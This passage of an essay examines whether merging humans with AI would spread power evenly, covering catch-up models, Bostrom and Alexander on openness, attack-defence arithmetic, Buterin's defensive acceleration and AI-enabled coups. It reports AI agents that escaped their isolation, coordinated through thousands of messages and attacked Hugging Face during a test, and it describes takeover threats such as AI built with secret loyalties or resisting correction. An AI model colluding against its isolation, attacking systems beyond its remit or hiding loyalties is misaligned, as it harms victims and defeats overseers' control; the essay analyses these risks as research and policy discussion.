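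In practice later users also copy. Let g be the natural logarithm of the ratio between the groups, d the early users' extra growth and c the rate at which later users close the gap by copying. Then g changes at the rate

g′ = d − c × g

and stops growing when g reaches d ÷ c. If d is 0.5 a year and c is 1, the early users never get more than 1.65 times ahead, however long the others wait. If copying is four times slower, the limit is 7.4. Once everyone has the same AI, d falls to zero. With c at 1, a twelvefold lead then shrinks to 2.5 times in a year and to 1.13 times in three. Nobody has measured c for users of AI, so these values only show how much depends on it.

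The result is very different if growth speeds up as capability rises. Tom Davidson explains why it might in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output, and so on. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

A simple equation for this is x′ = x^1.5, where x is what a group can do and x′ is how fast x rises. A group at 1 grows at 100% per unit of time, and a group at 4 grows at 200%. The table, which leaves out copying, starts when the later users get the AI, at which point the early users can do 1.18 times as much as the later users.

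| Time | Later users | Early users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 4 | 5.65 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 34 | 2.15 |
| 1.8 | 100 | 2,360 | 24 |

The early users' figure becomes infinite at about time 1.84. Real growth would hit a limit before then, because chips, energy and land would run short. But the ratio of the early users' figure to the later users' grows long before that point, although both groups follow the same equation and nobody holds anyone back. If the early users started with twelve times the later users' figure, theirs would become infinite at 0.57, before the later users' had doubled.

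### Whether a short lead could be decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for worrying that an early lead could last in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a project's lead, in technology and other things, that is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom argued that the outcome depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, compared with the gap between projects. If that takes weeks and the second project is six months behind, the first gets there alone, but if it takes ten years, several projects get there together. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's online summary of the relevant chapter, describes a lead of months as possibly enough.

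Readers debated the idea in an online reading group (KatjaGrace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). One gave the example of the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and the Incas, in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated empires of millions. Others replied that the Spanish had brought diseases to which the local people had no immunity, and that many local rebels had joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, answered that an AI seeking power would find human allies too.

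The AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. He also thought that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to be conquered by it. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change might be decisive, particularly one that took most of the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

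Christiano's numbers are out of date, but his reasoning holds up well. A 10,000-fold gain on a billion dollars is $10 trillion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft now expect to spend an average of over $180 billion each on capital investment in 2026, and a company spending that much would need only about a 55-fold gain to reach $10 trillion.

Kokotajlo's 2019 AI Impacts post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, summarises the sceptical view he had often heard. On this view, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. AI development should therefore resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many projects growing steadily while they trade with and steal from each other. If one did pull ahead, the others would form a coalition against it.

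Davidson asks the same question about countries and reaches a conclusion between the two. Accelerating growth favours whoever is biggest, but countries that trade grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

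Davidson finds copying the hardest objection to answer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because factories and workers are spread across the world. Workers in Germany might use an American AI to learn how to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He can see this happening if a small group staged a coup or a bloc of allies extended export controls on chips.

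A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disagreed with the essay about the effort needed, arguing that a country could pull away without blocking spying, leaks or imitation. These happen at an ordinary human pace, so if AI let a country progress a hundred times faster, its ideas would not leak correspondingly faster.

In the catch-up equation, the size of the lasting lead depends on whether AI speeds up copying as much as it speeds up the leaders' extra growth. With extra growth (d) at 0.5 and copying speed (c) at 1, the lead settled at 1.65. It settles at 148 if AI speeds up extra growth tenfold but not copying, and at 1.65 again if AI speeds up both tenfold. I think AI would speed up some copying, because a system that can do research can also study a rival's product to work out how it was made. But later users would need a strong AI of their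 own to do that, factories would still take time to build, and a leader who stopped selling would leave less to study.

Davidson also gives an example that fits merger closely. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy. If growth accelerates with size, 51 of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People might foresee this and refuse to take the first step, but starting with equal shares would not prevent the process.

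### Literacy, phones and enhancement

Supporters of premise 4 can point to technologies that began with a few people and reached nearly everyone. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, who writes about enhancing human abilities, gives literacy and computers as examples. In an interview excerpt reposted in The Dish's *Enhancing The World* (2012), he says that a computer is valuable partly because hundreds of millions of other people have one. Someone who was the only reader in the world would have some advantages but a much poorer life. Early users therefore have a reason to want others to catch up.

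That reason applies more to cooperation than to conflict. A merged person who wants a colleague to follow a complicated plan is better off if the colleague is merged too, but in a lawsuit or an election they are better off if their opponent is not merged.

Buchanan, the lawyer Tony Cole and the political scientist Robert Keohane examined the problem of innovations spreading slowly in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, reproduced in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009). They are hopeful about many technologies. Cheap calculators help people who are bad at arithmetic, mobile phones let poor people organise, and phone cameras let the public check on the police. Some drugs that improve thinking work best for those who start with the least ability.

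But they don't think technology spreads fairly on its own. If an innovation reaches only some people, or reaches the rest too slowly, the first group can come to dominate the others politically. Uneven access can also exclude people without anyone trying to dominate them. If most of a society became "enhanced cooperators" who could work together in new and very productive ways, anyone without the enhancement might be unable to take part. They would in effect become disabled, although nothing about them had changed. The same could happen to people without a merged AI.

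Literacy shows how slow catching up can be. Writing is about 5,000 years old, but most of the world's adults could not read until the twentieth century. For much of that time, small groups of officials and clergy kept the records and interpreted the laws for everyone else. Several states in the American South made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. Models of steady catching up leave out such efforts by people with an advantage to keep it.

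Buchanan, Cole and Keohane propose an international body, the Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, which could speed up the spread of a technology by allowing other firms to make it without the patent holder's consent. The institute would first warn the patent holder, privately and then publicly, that its product was spreading too slowly. An assembly of governments, charities and patent-holding firms could then authorise temporary licences in particular countries, and the institute would pay the patent holder a fair price.

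A scheme like this might work for a patented implant, since the implant would resemble a medicine. It would work much less well for a frontier model, because the owner protects the model mainly by keeping its weights secret. A rival with a licence but no weights could not run the model. The warnings and votes would also take longer than a lead of a few months.

Buchanan and others have argued that enhancements would not make injustice worse if they were cheap and available to all. The Hastings Center's *Cognition Enhancement and Technological Unemployment* suggests checking that against the history of information technology. Computers became cheap and common in rich countries, but the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz have argued that technology kept raising the demand for educated workers in the United States, and pay became more unequal when the supply of graduates failed to keep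 up. People need the ability to use a technology as well as access to it.

### Implants that go out of date

An early user of a brain implant might not stay ahead of later users, even if nobody tried to catch up. Sparrow's *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015) considers what would happen if enhancements improved as fast as phones and cameras do. Someone could buy a better exoskeleton, but a neural implant is harder to replace because surgery can leave scar tissue or damage the nerves that the next device would need. Some implants might work only if people receive them in childhood, while the brain can still learn to use them.

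Sparrow thinks people today are at their peak for twenty or thirty years. If each generation overtook the one before, that might shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, and younger people would then pull ahead of them for the rest of their lives. He calls this an "enhanced rat race" and thinks it could be a reason to ban some enhancements.

He argues against enhancement, but his argument supports premise 4. If the first users are stuck with the oldest devices, being first does little to keep them ahead. The support is limited, because an old implant could still connect its user to a new model, and a healthy user loses little from a slower link.

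Sparrow also expects the price of the best enhancement to stay roughly constant while older versions get cheaper. A government that paid for everyone's first implant would soon have to pay again to keep them up to date. People rich enough to keep buying the newest version would hold a lead through repeated upgrades.

### Whether AI narrows the gaps between its users

Even if everyone got the same AI, differences in skill might still decide who benefits, and early users would have had more practice. Researchers have run many experiments on this with ordinary chatbots and assistants. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments before reporting its own.

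Early studies mostly found that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gradually gave its 5,172 customer-support agents an AI that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30 to 34%, while the most experienced hardly changed. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 professionals with degrees short writing tasks and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished much faster, and the quality of their work rose by about 0.45 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the average). The weaker writers gained most. In a study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, AI improved the weaker half's work by about 43% and the stronger half's by 17%.

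Other studies found instead that AI mainly helped people who were already successful or experienced. Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly gave some small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Revenue and profit did not change significantly on average, because owners who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. Simone Daniotti and colleagues studied more than 160,000 software developers and found that the gains were concentrated among experienced ones, with little benefit for those early in their careers.

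In late 2025 Cruces and colleagues tested the role of education directly. They recruited 1,174 people aged 25 to 45 in Argentina, some who had completed at least half of a degree or similar qualification and others with less education. Each person had to answer an email from an imaginary boss, using several documents to work out what had gone wrong in a business and propose a solution. A random half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, and the best answers earned about $18 in gift cards. The table gives average scores in standard deviations relative to the less educated group without AI.

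| Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |

When everyone had AI, the gap between the more and less educated groups shrank by three quarters, from 0.55 to 0.14. The more educated group would have led by 1.38 if they alone had been given AI, and the less educated group would have led by 0.69 if they alone had been given it. In this task, having AI mattered more than having a degree, so the order in which people get AI could matter a great deal.

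Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better, by 0.17, than less educated people who hadn't, but they were still 0.20 behind more educated people who had used it. People who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task even with little effort, but they did much better on the follow-up only if they had also worked hard. So people can learn something from practice with an AI, but they learn much less if they hand the work over to it.

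Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found that skill at using AI mattered more than general ability. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while others could use anything except large language models. Those with ChatGPT did better on average in the final exam. Their grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained most, but their skill at prompting the AI and checking its answers did. Students who were bad at this gained little or even did worse.

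The study was small, and the students were using a language model to learn about language models, which may have favoured those already familiar with them. Still, it suggests that early users could have an advantage in skill even after everyone has the same AI. That skill also looks teachable, since giving beginners a simple map of the topics to study reduced the differences between them.

The studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Gaps narrowed most where somebody had already defined the task and the AI could supply the missing skill, but the Kenyan owners had to decide for themselves which problem to raise and which advice to follow. Merged people would face such decisions all day, because merger is supposed to leave them to choose what is worth doing, so I would give the Kenyan result more weight than its size suggests. Participants in all these experiments typed to an AI and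 read its replies. Nobody has yet tested whether a closer link, such as a brain interface, would narrow these gaps or widen them.

### Falling prices

The price of a given level of AI has fallen quickly. Stanford's AI Index found that the cheapest model able to match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a standard test cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. In a 2025 study of several tests, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI wasn't sure they would last.

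More recent results suggest that prices have kept falling fast. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, in December 2024, at an estimated $4,500 a puzzle. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents a puzzle, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test.

These rates give a rough estimate of how long a poorer person has to wait. If prices fall by a factor of f each year, someone with a budget R times smaller gets the same capability after ln R ÷ ln f years. Someone with a thousandth of a rich user's budget would wait about 1.8 years at the median rate and 3.1 years at the slowest. If the rich user's growth rate were 50 percentage points a year higher during the wait, their lead would be 2.4 times in the first case and 4.8 times in the second. Either lead would be a large inequality, but well short of decisive.

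The best available AI has not become cheaper in the same way. ChatGPT's first paid plan cost $20 a month in February 2023. In December 2024 OpenAI added a $200 plan for people who wanted heavier use of its strongest models. A long job for an agent also uses far more tokens than a chat, so a user's bill can rise even as the price per token falls. Sparrow expected much the same of enhancements, with later users able to count on getting what early users had, but only after the early users had moved to something better.

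The price of implants may not fall the way the price of AI tokens has. Companies can make tokens cheaper with better chips and smaller models, but implanting a device takes a surgeon or surgical robot, an operating theatre and someone to look after the patient. A device that worked from outside the skull, like the one Merge Labs hopes to build, would avoid the cost of surgery.

### Who gets the best models first

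The people who make a new model are the first to use it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its staff had about seven months with a model that nobody else could buy. OpenAI spent much of that time on safety testing, which is a good reason to wait, but the delay still gave its staff a lead.

Companies now add a stage before general release in which only selected organisations get access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to such a group so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that on 7 August the company had paused some internal work on the model until it could apply stronger controls. On 3 September a limited set of organisations began to get access, and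 OpenAI said paying ChatGPT users would follow within days.

So the public was only weeks behind for most purposes, but the delay has no fixed end for hacking and defending computers. The public version of Astra refuses advanced requests of that kind, and OpenAI planned to limit the full capability to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

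Giving defenders a head start of some months may prevent a great deal of harm, because they can fix flaws in widely used software before attackers find them. But it also means that a company decides who counts as a defender. Someone who wanted a merged AI to protect them against a stronger opponent would have to hope that the company had given them early access.

For premise 4, the laboratories' lead matters most, because they are the most likely to use AI to build better AI, as Altman and Pachocki plan to at OpenAI. Competition offers some protection against one laboratory pulling far ahead, since several are close together and a gain by one gives the others reason to hurry. It does less to protect the public, because each laboratory has its next model before anyone else does.

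Each laboratory also renews its lead with every release, and the same delay can leave others further behind if progress speeds up. If capability doubles every year, someone who is always seven months behind has two thirds of the leaders' capability. If AI research sped up until capability doubled every month, the same seven months would leave them with less than a hundredth.

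## Whether many empowered people can restrain a dangerous few

If the first four premises were true, billions of people would each have a strong AI that nobody could take away, and the early users would have lost their lead. Some people would still want to rule or kill the others. The fifth premise is that everyone else would stop them.

### Dr. Evil and the planet Krypton

In a 2015 interview with OpenAI's founders, Steven Levy asked whether their technology would empower him if he were Dr. Evil. Sam Altman's answer, which Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* reproduces, was that most humans are good and together can contain the bad ones, and he expected "many, many AIs" to do the same. He added that if there were only one very powerful AI and Dr. Evil got hold of it, nothing could counteract him.

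Musk made the same point with his remark about Superman. On a planet of Kryptonians, a Superman with Hitler's character would be no stronger than anyone else, and the police could arrest him. Elektor, an electronics magazine, concluded from the interview that AI that developed as part of people would be as good and as bad for humanity as people now are for each other. That is not reassuring, because the proposal would greatly increase people's power to hurt each other.

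Equal strength protects people well against a would-be ruler, who has to keep everyone else down for years while they look for a way to resist, but less well against someone who only wants to destroy. If every Kryptonian could flatten a city with one blow, the others might catch the attacker within minutes, but the city would already be gone. Anyone who could plausibly threaten to do this could also demand obedience.

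### Alexander's fable of the home-made bomb

The American psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to the interview on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Should AI Be Open?*, the post that Hassabis sent to Musk. The post opens with a fable set around 1920, in which a group of rich and clever people fear that the first country to build an atomic bomb will rule the world. They discover a bomb that needs no uranium, only parts from a Model T car engine, though anyone who assembles it slightly wrong will blow up half the planet. Since no country can now monopolise the bomb, they think they have solved the problem and send the instructions to every household, and within a week people have blown up both halves of the planet.

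Altman's answer relied on most people being good, but in the fable, one mistake by a good person is enough to cause harm.

Alexander then replaced Dr. Evil with two researchers, Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good will test an AI until sure that it is safe, while Dr. Amoral wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good can win only with an unfair advantage, such as having all the best researchers. If Dr. Good publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can use it the same day, so the pace of development depends on the most careless person in the world.

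This matters most if AI improves in a hard takeoff, a sudden jump in ability that also worried Sutskever. Alexander thought one was possible because evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. If AI went from the level of a cow to far beyond humans in a month, people would "have" AIs for almost no time, so it would hardly matter how evenly they shared them.

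Alexander also objected that Altman and Levy both assumed somebody would be able to use a superintelligent AI. Software often follows its instructions in ways its makers didn't intend. Google can correct its maps when they send a driver towards a cliff, but a powerful AI might resist correction. He joked that if Dr. Evil controlled the first superintelligence, people should weep for joy, because that would mean somebody could control it.

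So he saw publication as a trade-off. It guards against monopoly and does little harm if progress is slow and AI is easy to control, but otherwise it makes extinction more likely. He thought monopoly was much less bad than extinction. Governments had threatened to break up Microsoft, and he expected them to act against any company that became a quarter as powerful as they were. The United States had also mostly failed to press its advantage when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

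This last part is the weakest because it assumes that the government does not hold the monopoly itself. America's nuclear monopoly also lasted only four years, and the US government depended on voters, soldiers and scientists who could refuse to cooperate. Merger does not resolve Alexander's doubt about control, though, because the definition of merger already assumes that the AI is loyal.

### Bostrom on many competing AIs

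In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom examined the same dispute in more detail. He separated alignment, which he called the control problem, from the political problem of getting the people who hold such an AI to use it for the common good. He used "openness" to mean publishing code and scientific ideas promptly.

If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose an otherwise finished AI needs six more months of safety work. A developer with a long lead can do this work and stay ahead, but one with twenty rivals just behind will probably lose the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. If each rival had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of being willing to skip the safety work, the chance that at least one would skip it would be 27% with three rivals and 88% with twenty.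 Developers face the same pressure if the safe version of an AI runs more slowly.

Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI. But he thought openness also makes a singleton less likely, meaning a world order with a single top-level decision-making agency, which could be a dictatorship or could take many people's wishes into account. Without a singleton, the world's safety depends on defence always being possible. His example is a cheap engineered microbe that nobody can afford to guard against. If many independent people could make it, he expected one of them eventually to release it, whether by accident, for blackmail, in a war or to end the world.

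He also doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. AIs that share a template may share its flaws, and openness encourages developers to use the same template. AIs might compete for customers as companies do, but companies compete peacefully because a state enforces the law. Without such a state, people might resemble the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to side with whichever great power looked likely to win.

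An incident in July 2026 supports the worry about shared flaws. During a test of hacking skills, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Having many AIs did not prevent the attack. These agents all came from one company and did not each answer to a different person, so they are a poor model of a merged population, though a better one of a population whose agents nearly all come from three or four suppliers.

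Part of Bostrom's argument applies only weakly to a merger that works as a paid service. Customers with a personal AGI don't receive its code, so giving a billion people accounts doesn't make the race between laboratories closer. His point about the microbe applies however people get their AI, provided that the AI can and will help make one.

### The arithmetic of rare attackers

The balance of attack and defence is how the resources needed to do a certain harm compare with those needed to prevent it. Castle walls favoured defence because a few soldiers could hold them against many. Missiles favour attack when an interceptor costs more than the missile it shoots down.

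The balance matters even if almost everyone is good. Suppose that out of a billion people with powerful AIs, 100 attempt a catastrophe, and defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt. The chance that they stop all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance that at least one attack succeeds.

| Chance of stopping each attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
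|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The other 999,999,900 people reduce the risk only if they raise the chance of stopping each attempt or reduce the number of people who try. The risk also accumulates over time. With 100 attempts every year, a defence that stopped 99.99% of them would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in a century. To cut that chance to 1%, defenders would have to stop all but one attempt in a million.

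Altman's side can use the same numbers. Defenders outnumber each attacker ten million to one. If everyone else lent 1% of their AI's working time to defence, the equivalent of 100,000 AIs would be working against each attacker's one, so defence could take tens of thousands of times as much AI work as attack and still succeed. But the help has to arrive in time and in a useful form. A programmer who fixes a software flaw protects everyone who installs the update, whereas a vaccine against a new disease still has to be given to billions of people.

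The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 100 attackers followed the same recipe, and defenders had a 99% chance of having blocked it, the chance of a catastrophe would be only 1%, but if one happened, all 100 attackers would succeed. Real attackers would fall somewhere between independence and a shared recipe. Better AI would probably give them more recipes to choose from.

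A 99% success rate is excellent against harms short of catastrophe. Suppose 10,000 of the billion people try to commit fraud, defenders stop 99% of them, and each of the other 100 steals £50,000. The loss is £5 million, or half a penny per person, and the victims can claim on insurance. Altman's comparison with the way people contain criminals today fits this case well, because people neither expect nor need the police to stop every burglary. Premise 5 can therefore hold for most crimes and fail for the few that a society could not recover from.

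### Hacking, and the hope of an early warning

AI has so far helped attackers and defenders most in software. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, three days after it ended. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Defenders noticed quickly, but not in time to prevent the break-in.

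Giving defenders the best models first helps only if people install the repairs. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by six or seven months in cybersecurity, which is roughly how long defenders have. If the number of vulnerable computers halved every two months, an eighth would still be vulnerable after six months, but if it halved every six months, half would be. Hospitals and small councils often update slowly, and an AI that finds flaws faster does not change that unless it can also install the repairs.

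Alexander returned to the subject in 2026 in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, had signed a letter supporting open-weights AI. Anthropic had not signed, but said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities. Alexander is now neutral. In 2015 he had pictured AI as a set of algorithms that could leak and put anyone on a par with a leading laboratory. Progress has since proved to depend on huge amounts of compute, so people who download a model can use it but can't easily improve on it.

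He expects governments to act after a first, limited disaster, which he calls a foreshock. If criminals use open models to steal billions, the public will demand a ban long before the internet collapses. He thinks bioterrorism is more frightening but most bioterrorists are bad at it. Among the non-state attacks Wikipedia lists, the median death toll is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so he expects a small attack to cause panic before a much deadlier one happens.

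Alexander himself raises the strongest counterargument, that bioterrorism may be too rare to give a warning in time. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, or three years if effectiveness doubles every four months. If there were one serious attempt every five years on average, the chance of no attempt, and so no warning, in those three years would be about 55%. Both rates are guesses, and Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier.

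His reasons for staying calm also give little support to premise 5. He relies partly on closed models staying about six months ahead of open ones, so that their owners can warn people and prepare. In that case, the public is safe because a few companies have better AI than everyone else. He also relies on governments to ban things. Neither safeguard involves equally powerful citizens restraining each other.

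*Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests a middle course, in which developers would release models in tiers and assess each model's risks to decide how open it should be. It finds that developers currently have no common standard for these decisions. A good standard would reduce the number of people who could cause a disaster, but whoever applied it could withhold capability from others, which premise 3 was supposed to rule out.

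### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, has offered the best answer to the problem of rare attackers. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) and *d/acc* (2025), he argues for "differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than attack others and don't hand power to a central authority.

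Buterin thinks that spreading power and strengthening defence depend on each other. Democratic and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy. Where it is hard, he expects a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest. He criticises people who want to spread AI widely but pay too little attention to defence. They might prevent the dictatorship they fear, but they would leave the world open to a catastrophe or to someone who poses as its protector and then stays in charge permanently. Premise 5 could therefore fail in a way that also undermines the conclusion of the merger argument, since frightened people might give up their equality for safety.

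He illustrates the alternative with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears in a city where filters already clean the indoor air. Within a day, people can update their pocket devices to detect it on the breath. About 60% of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay home if they test positive, and the outbreak disappears within two months. An example with invented numbers shows why partial cooperation can be enough. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters halve this to 1.5. If 60% of people then cut their own spreading by two thirds, the average falls by another 40%, to 0.9. The epidemic then shrinks, because each infected person infects fewer than one other on average.

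The defence in the story works without anyone having to find the person who released the virus, read anyone's messages or own a better AI than the attacker. It also protects against laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks. But somebody has to install the filters beforehand, and the virus in the story behaves much like Covid. Buterin does not prove that a similar defence exists for every weapon that a superintelligent AI might invent.

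Buterin also supports merger. He would build AI as a tool first, then use brain interfaces and other devices to tighten the feedback between people and AI, until superintelligence is a close combination of the two. He wants the law to make users liable for what their AI does, which would encourage companies to build what he calls "mecha suits for the human mind" instead of independent machines. Because many users could never pay for a catastrophe, he would consider making others liable too, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it.

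The critics Buterin found most persuasive told him there might not be enough time to build defences. If AI matches humans within about three years and far exceeds them three years after that, defences that take decades to build will come too late. He proposed an emergency measure in case liability proved too weak. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit every week, and withholding it could cut the world's compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two. The permit would cover every chip or none, so the signatories could not exempt their allies.

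Buterin would exempt laptops and other consumer hardware, but most personal agents run in data centres, so the pause would also switch off most people's merged AI. Those who had merged would lose part of themselves for a year or two because three organisations decided it. Buterin may be right that this is better than a catastrophe. But even he, a firm believer in decentralisation, wants a few institutions to be able to stop everyone at once.

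### How a few could seize power without human help

The strongest case for taking such risks is that the alternative could be worse. Buterin points out that "humans in the loop", meaning people who have to carry out an order, have prevented nuclear war, let the Berlin Wall open peacefully and saved lives during the Holocaust. A dictator with a robot army could invade a neighbour within hours of losing his temper. Distance and inattention used to limit even the worst governments, and AI surveillance could remove those limits. Buterin noted in 2023 that OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and feared that similar methods could let 500 people, or a board of five, rule a country.

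*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that person. Someone inside a company could build secret loyalties into AI that others, including armies, then buy and trust. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. In each case, the plotters would need much less human cooperation than earlier plotters did.

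The calculation for rare attackers also applies to powerful organisations. Suppose five of them controlled all the strongest AI, and each had a 1% chance per year of using it to take over. Over 20 years that makes 100 chances, and the probability that at least one would do it is again 63%. Anyone who rejects widespread AI because one person in ten million might misuse it faces the same problem with the five organisations. A takeover might be less bad than extinction, because people can sometimes overthrow a dictator, but a regime with robot soldiers and complete surveillance might be close to permanent.

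Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes him as saying that the short-term dangers of proprietary AI that mediates what everyone reads are considerably greater than any "imagined catastrophe" from misuse of open models. His argument is about the short term, and the disasters that worry Alexander and Bostrom come later. AI safety researchers disagreed about this from early on. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought many of them were justified in fearing that too few people would decide what values advanced AI should have.

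It isn't clear that merger would do much to stop a coup. Citizens with good agents might notice a plot sooner, compare evidence and organise protests. But if the army's robots obeyed one man, his opponents' agents could not make the robots refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose remedies aimed at the places where a plot would start. They want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, independent auditors to check those systems for hidden loyalties, several institutions to have access to the best capabilities, and no small group to be able to command most of an army's AI. These measures could work with a few dozen independent bodies watching each other, without everyone being equally powerful.

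### Why billions of wills do not add up to a choice

Musk thought merger would also let humanity decide together. He told Wait But Why that if AI were linked to the sum of many people's wills, the result would be what many people wanted, "because it would be a function of their will". But the result could depend on what everyone wanted and still be something nobody wanted.

Suppose the world has a billion people, and each can have their agent do something, such as using up clean water, that earns them £100 and costs every person a five-millionth of a pound. Each action costs £200 in total, twice the gain, but the person who orders it bears almost none of that cost, so every loyal agent goes ahead. Each person gains £100 from their own agent and loses £200 to everyone's agents together, so they would all have been better off if none of them had done it. This happens without anyone misusing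 their AI or dominating anyone else, and a faster link to the AI would only have let them do it sooner.

Supporters of merger can reasonably reply that personal AI agents could negotiate for people. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people would settle conflicts like this themselves. Suppose a factory gains £5,000 by running at night, and the noise costs each of 10,000 neighbours £2, or £20,000 in all. If each neighbour paid the factory £1 to stop, it would receive £10,000 and both sides would gain. Today, contacting each neighbour and getting their agreement might cost £3, a total of £30,000, so the deal fails. If agents could do it for a penny per neighbour, it would cost £100.

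Buterin hopes that brain interfaces could help people cooperate by conveying their thoughts and intentions in more detail. He also likes pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's statements and software looks for the ones opposing groups agree on. In the interview *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss "sanctuary technology", which would help people stay safe and coordinate without taking away their freedom to act.

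Easier bargaining would solve many small disputes, and it may be the most attractive thing a merged society could offer. It works less well when everyone has to agree. If neighbours had to pay together to stop a noise, each would do best if the others paid, so a loyal agent might say that its user didn't mind the noise. The agents could agree to pay only if, say, 9,000 neighbours joined, which would reduce the temptation but not remove it. Bargaining also favours richer people and rewards threats, so someone who could release a microbe might demand payment not to. Larger populations have far more possible alliances. Wait But Why, explaining why cities produce so many ideas, counts 26 possible groups among five people and 1,048,555 among twenty. Any of those groups might try to make a deal at everyone else's expense.

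Voting also has a problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Suppose a dangerous AI has appeared and people must choose whether to pause all AI, ration it or carry on as before. They are split into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pause | Ration | Carry on |
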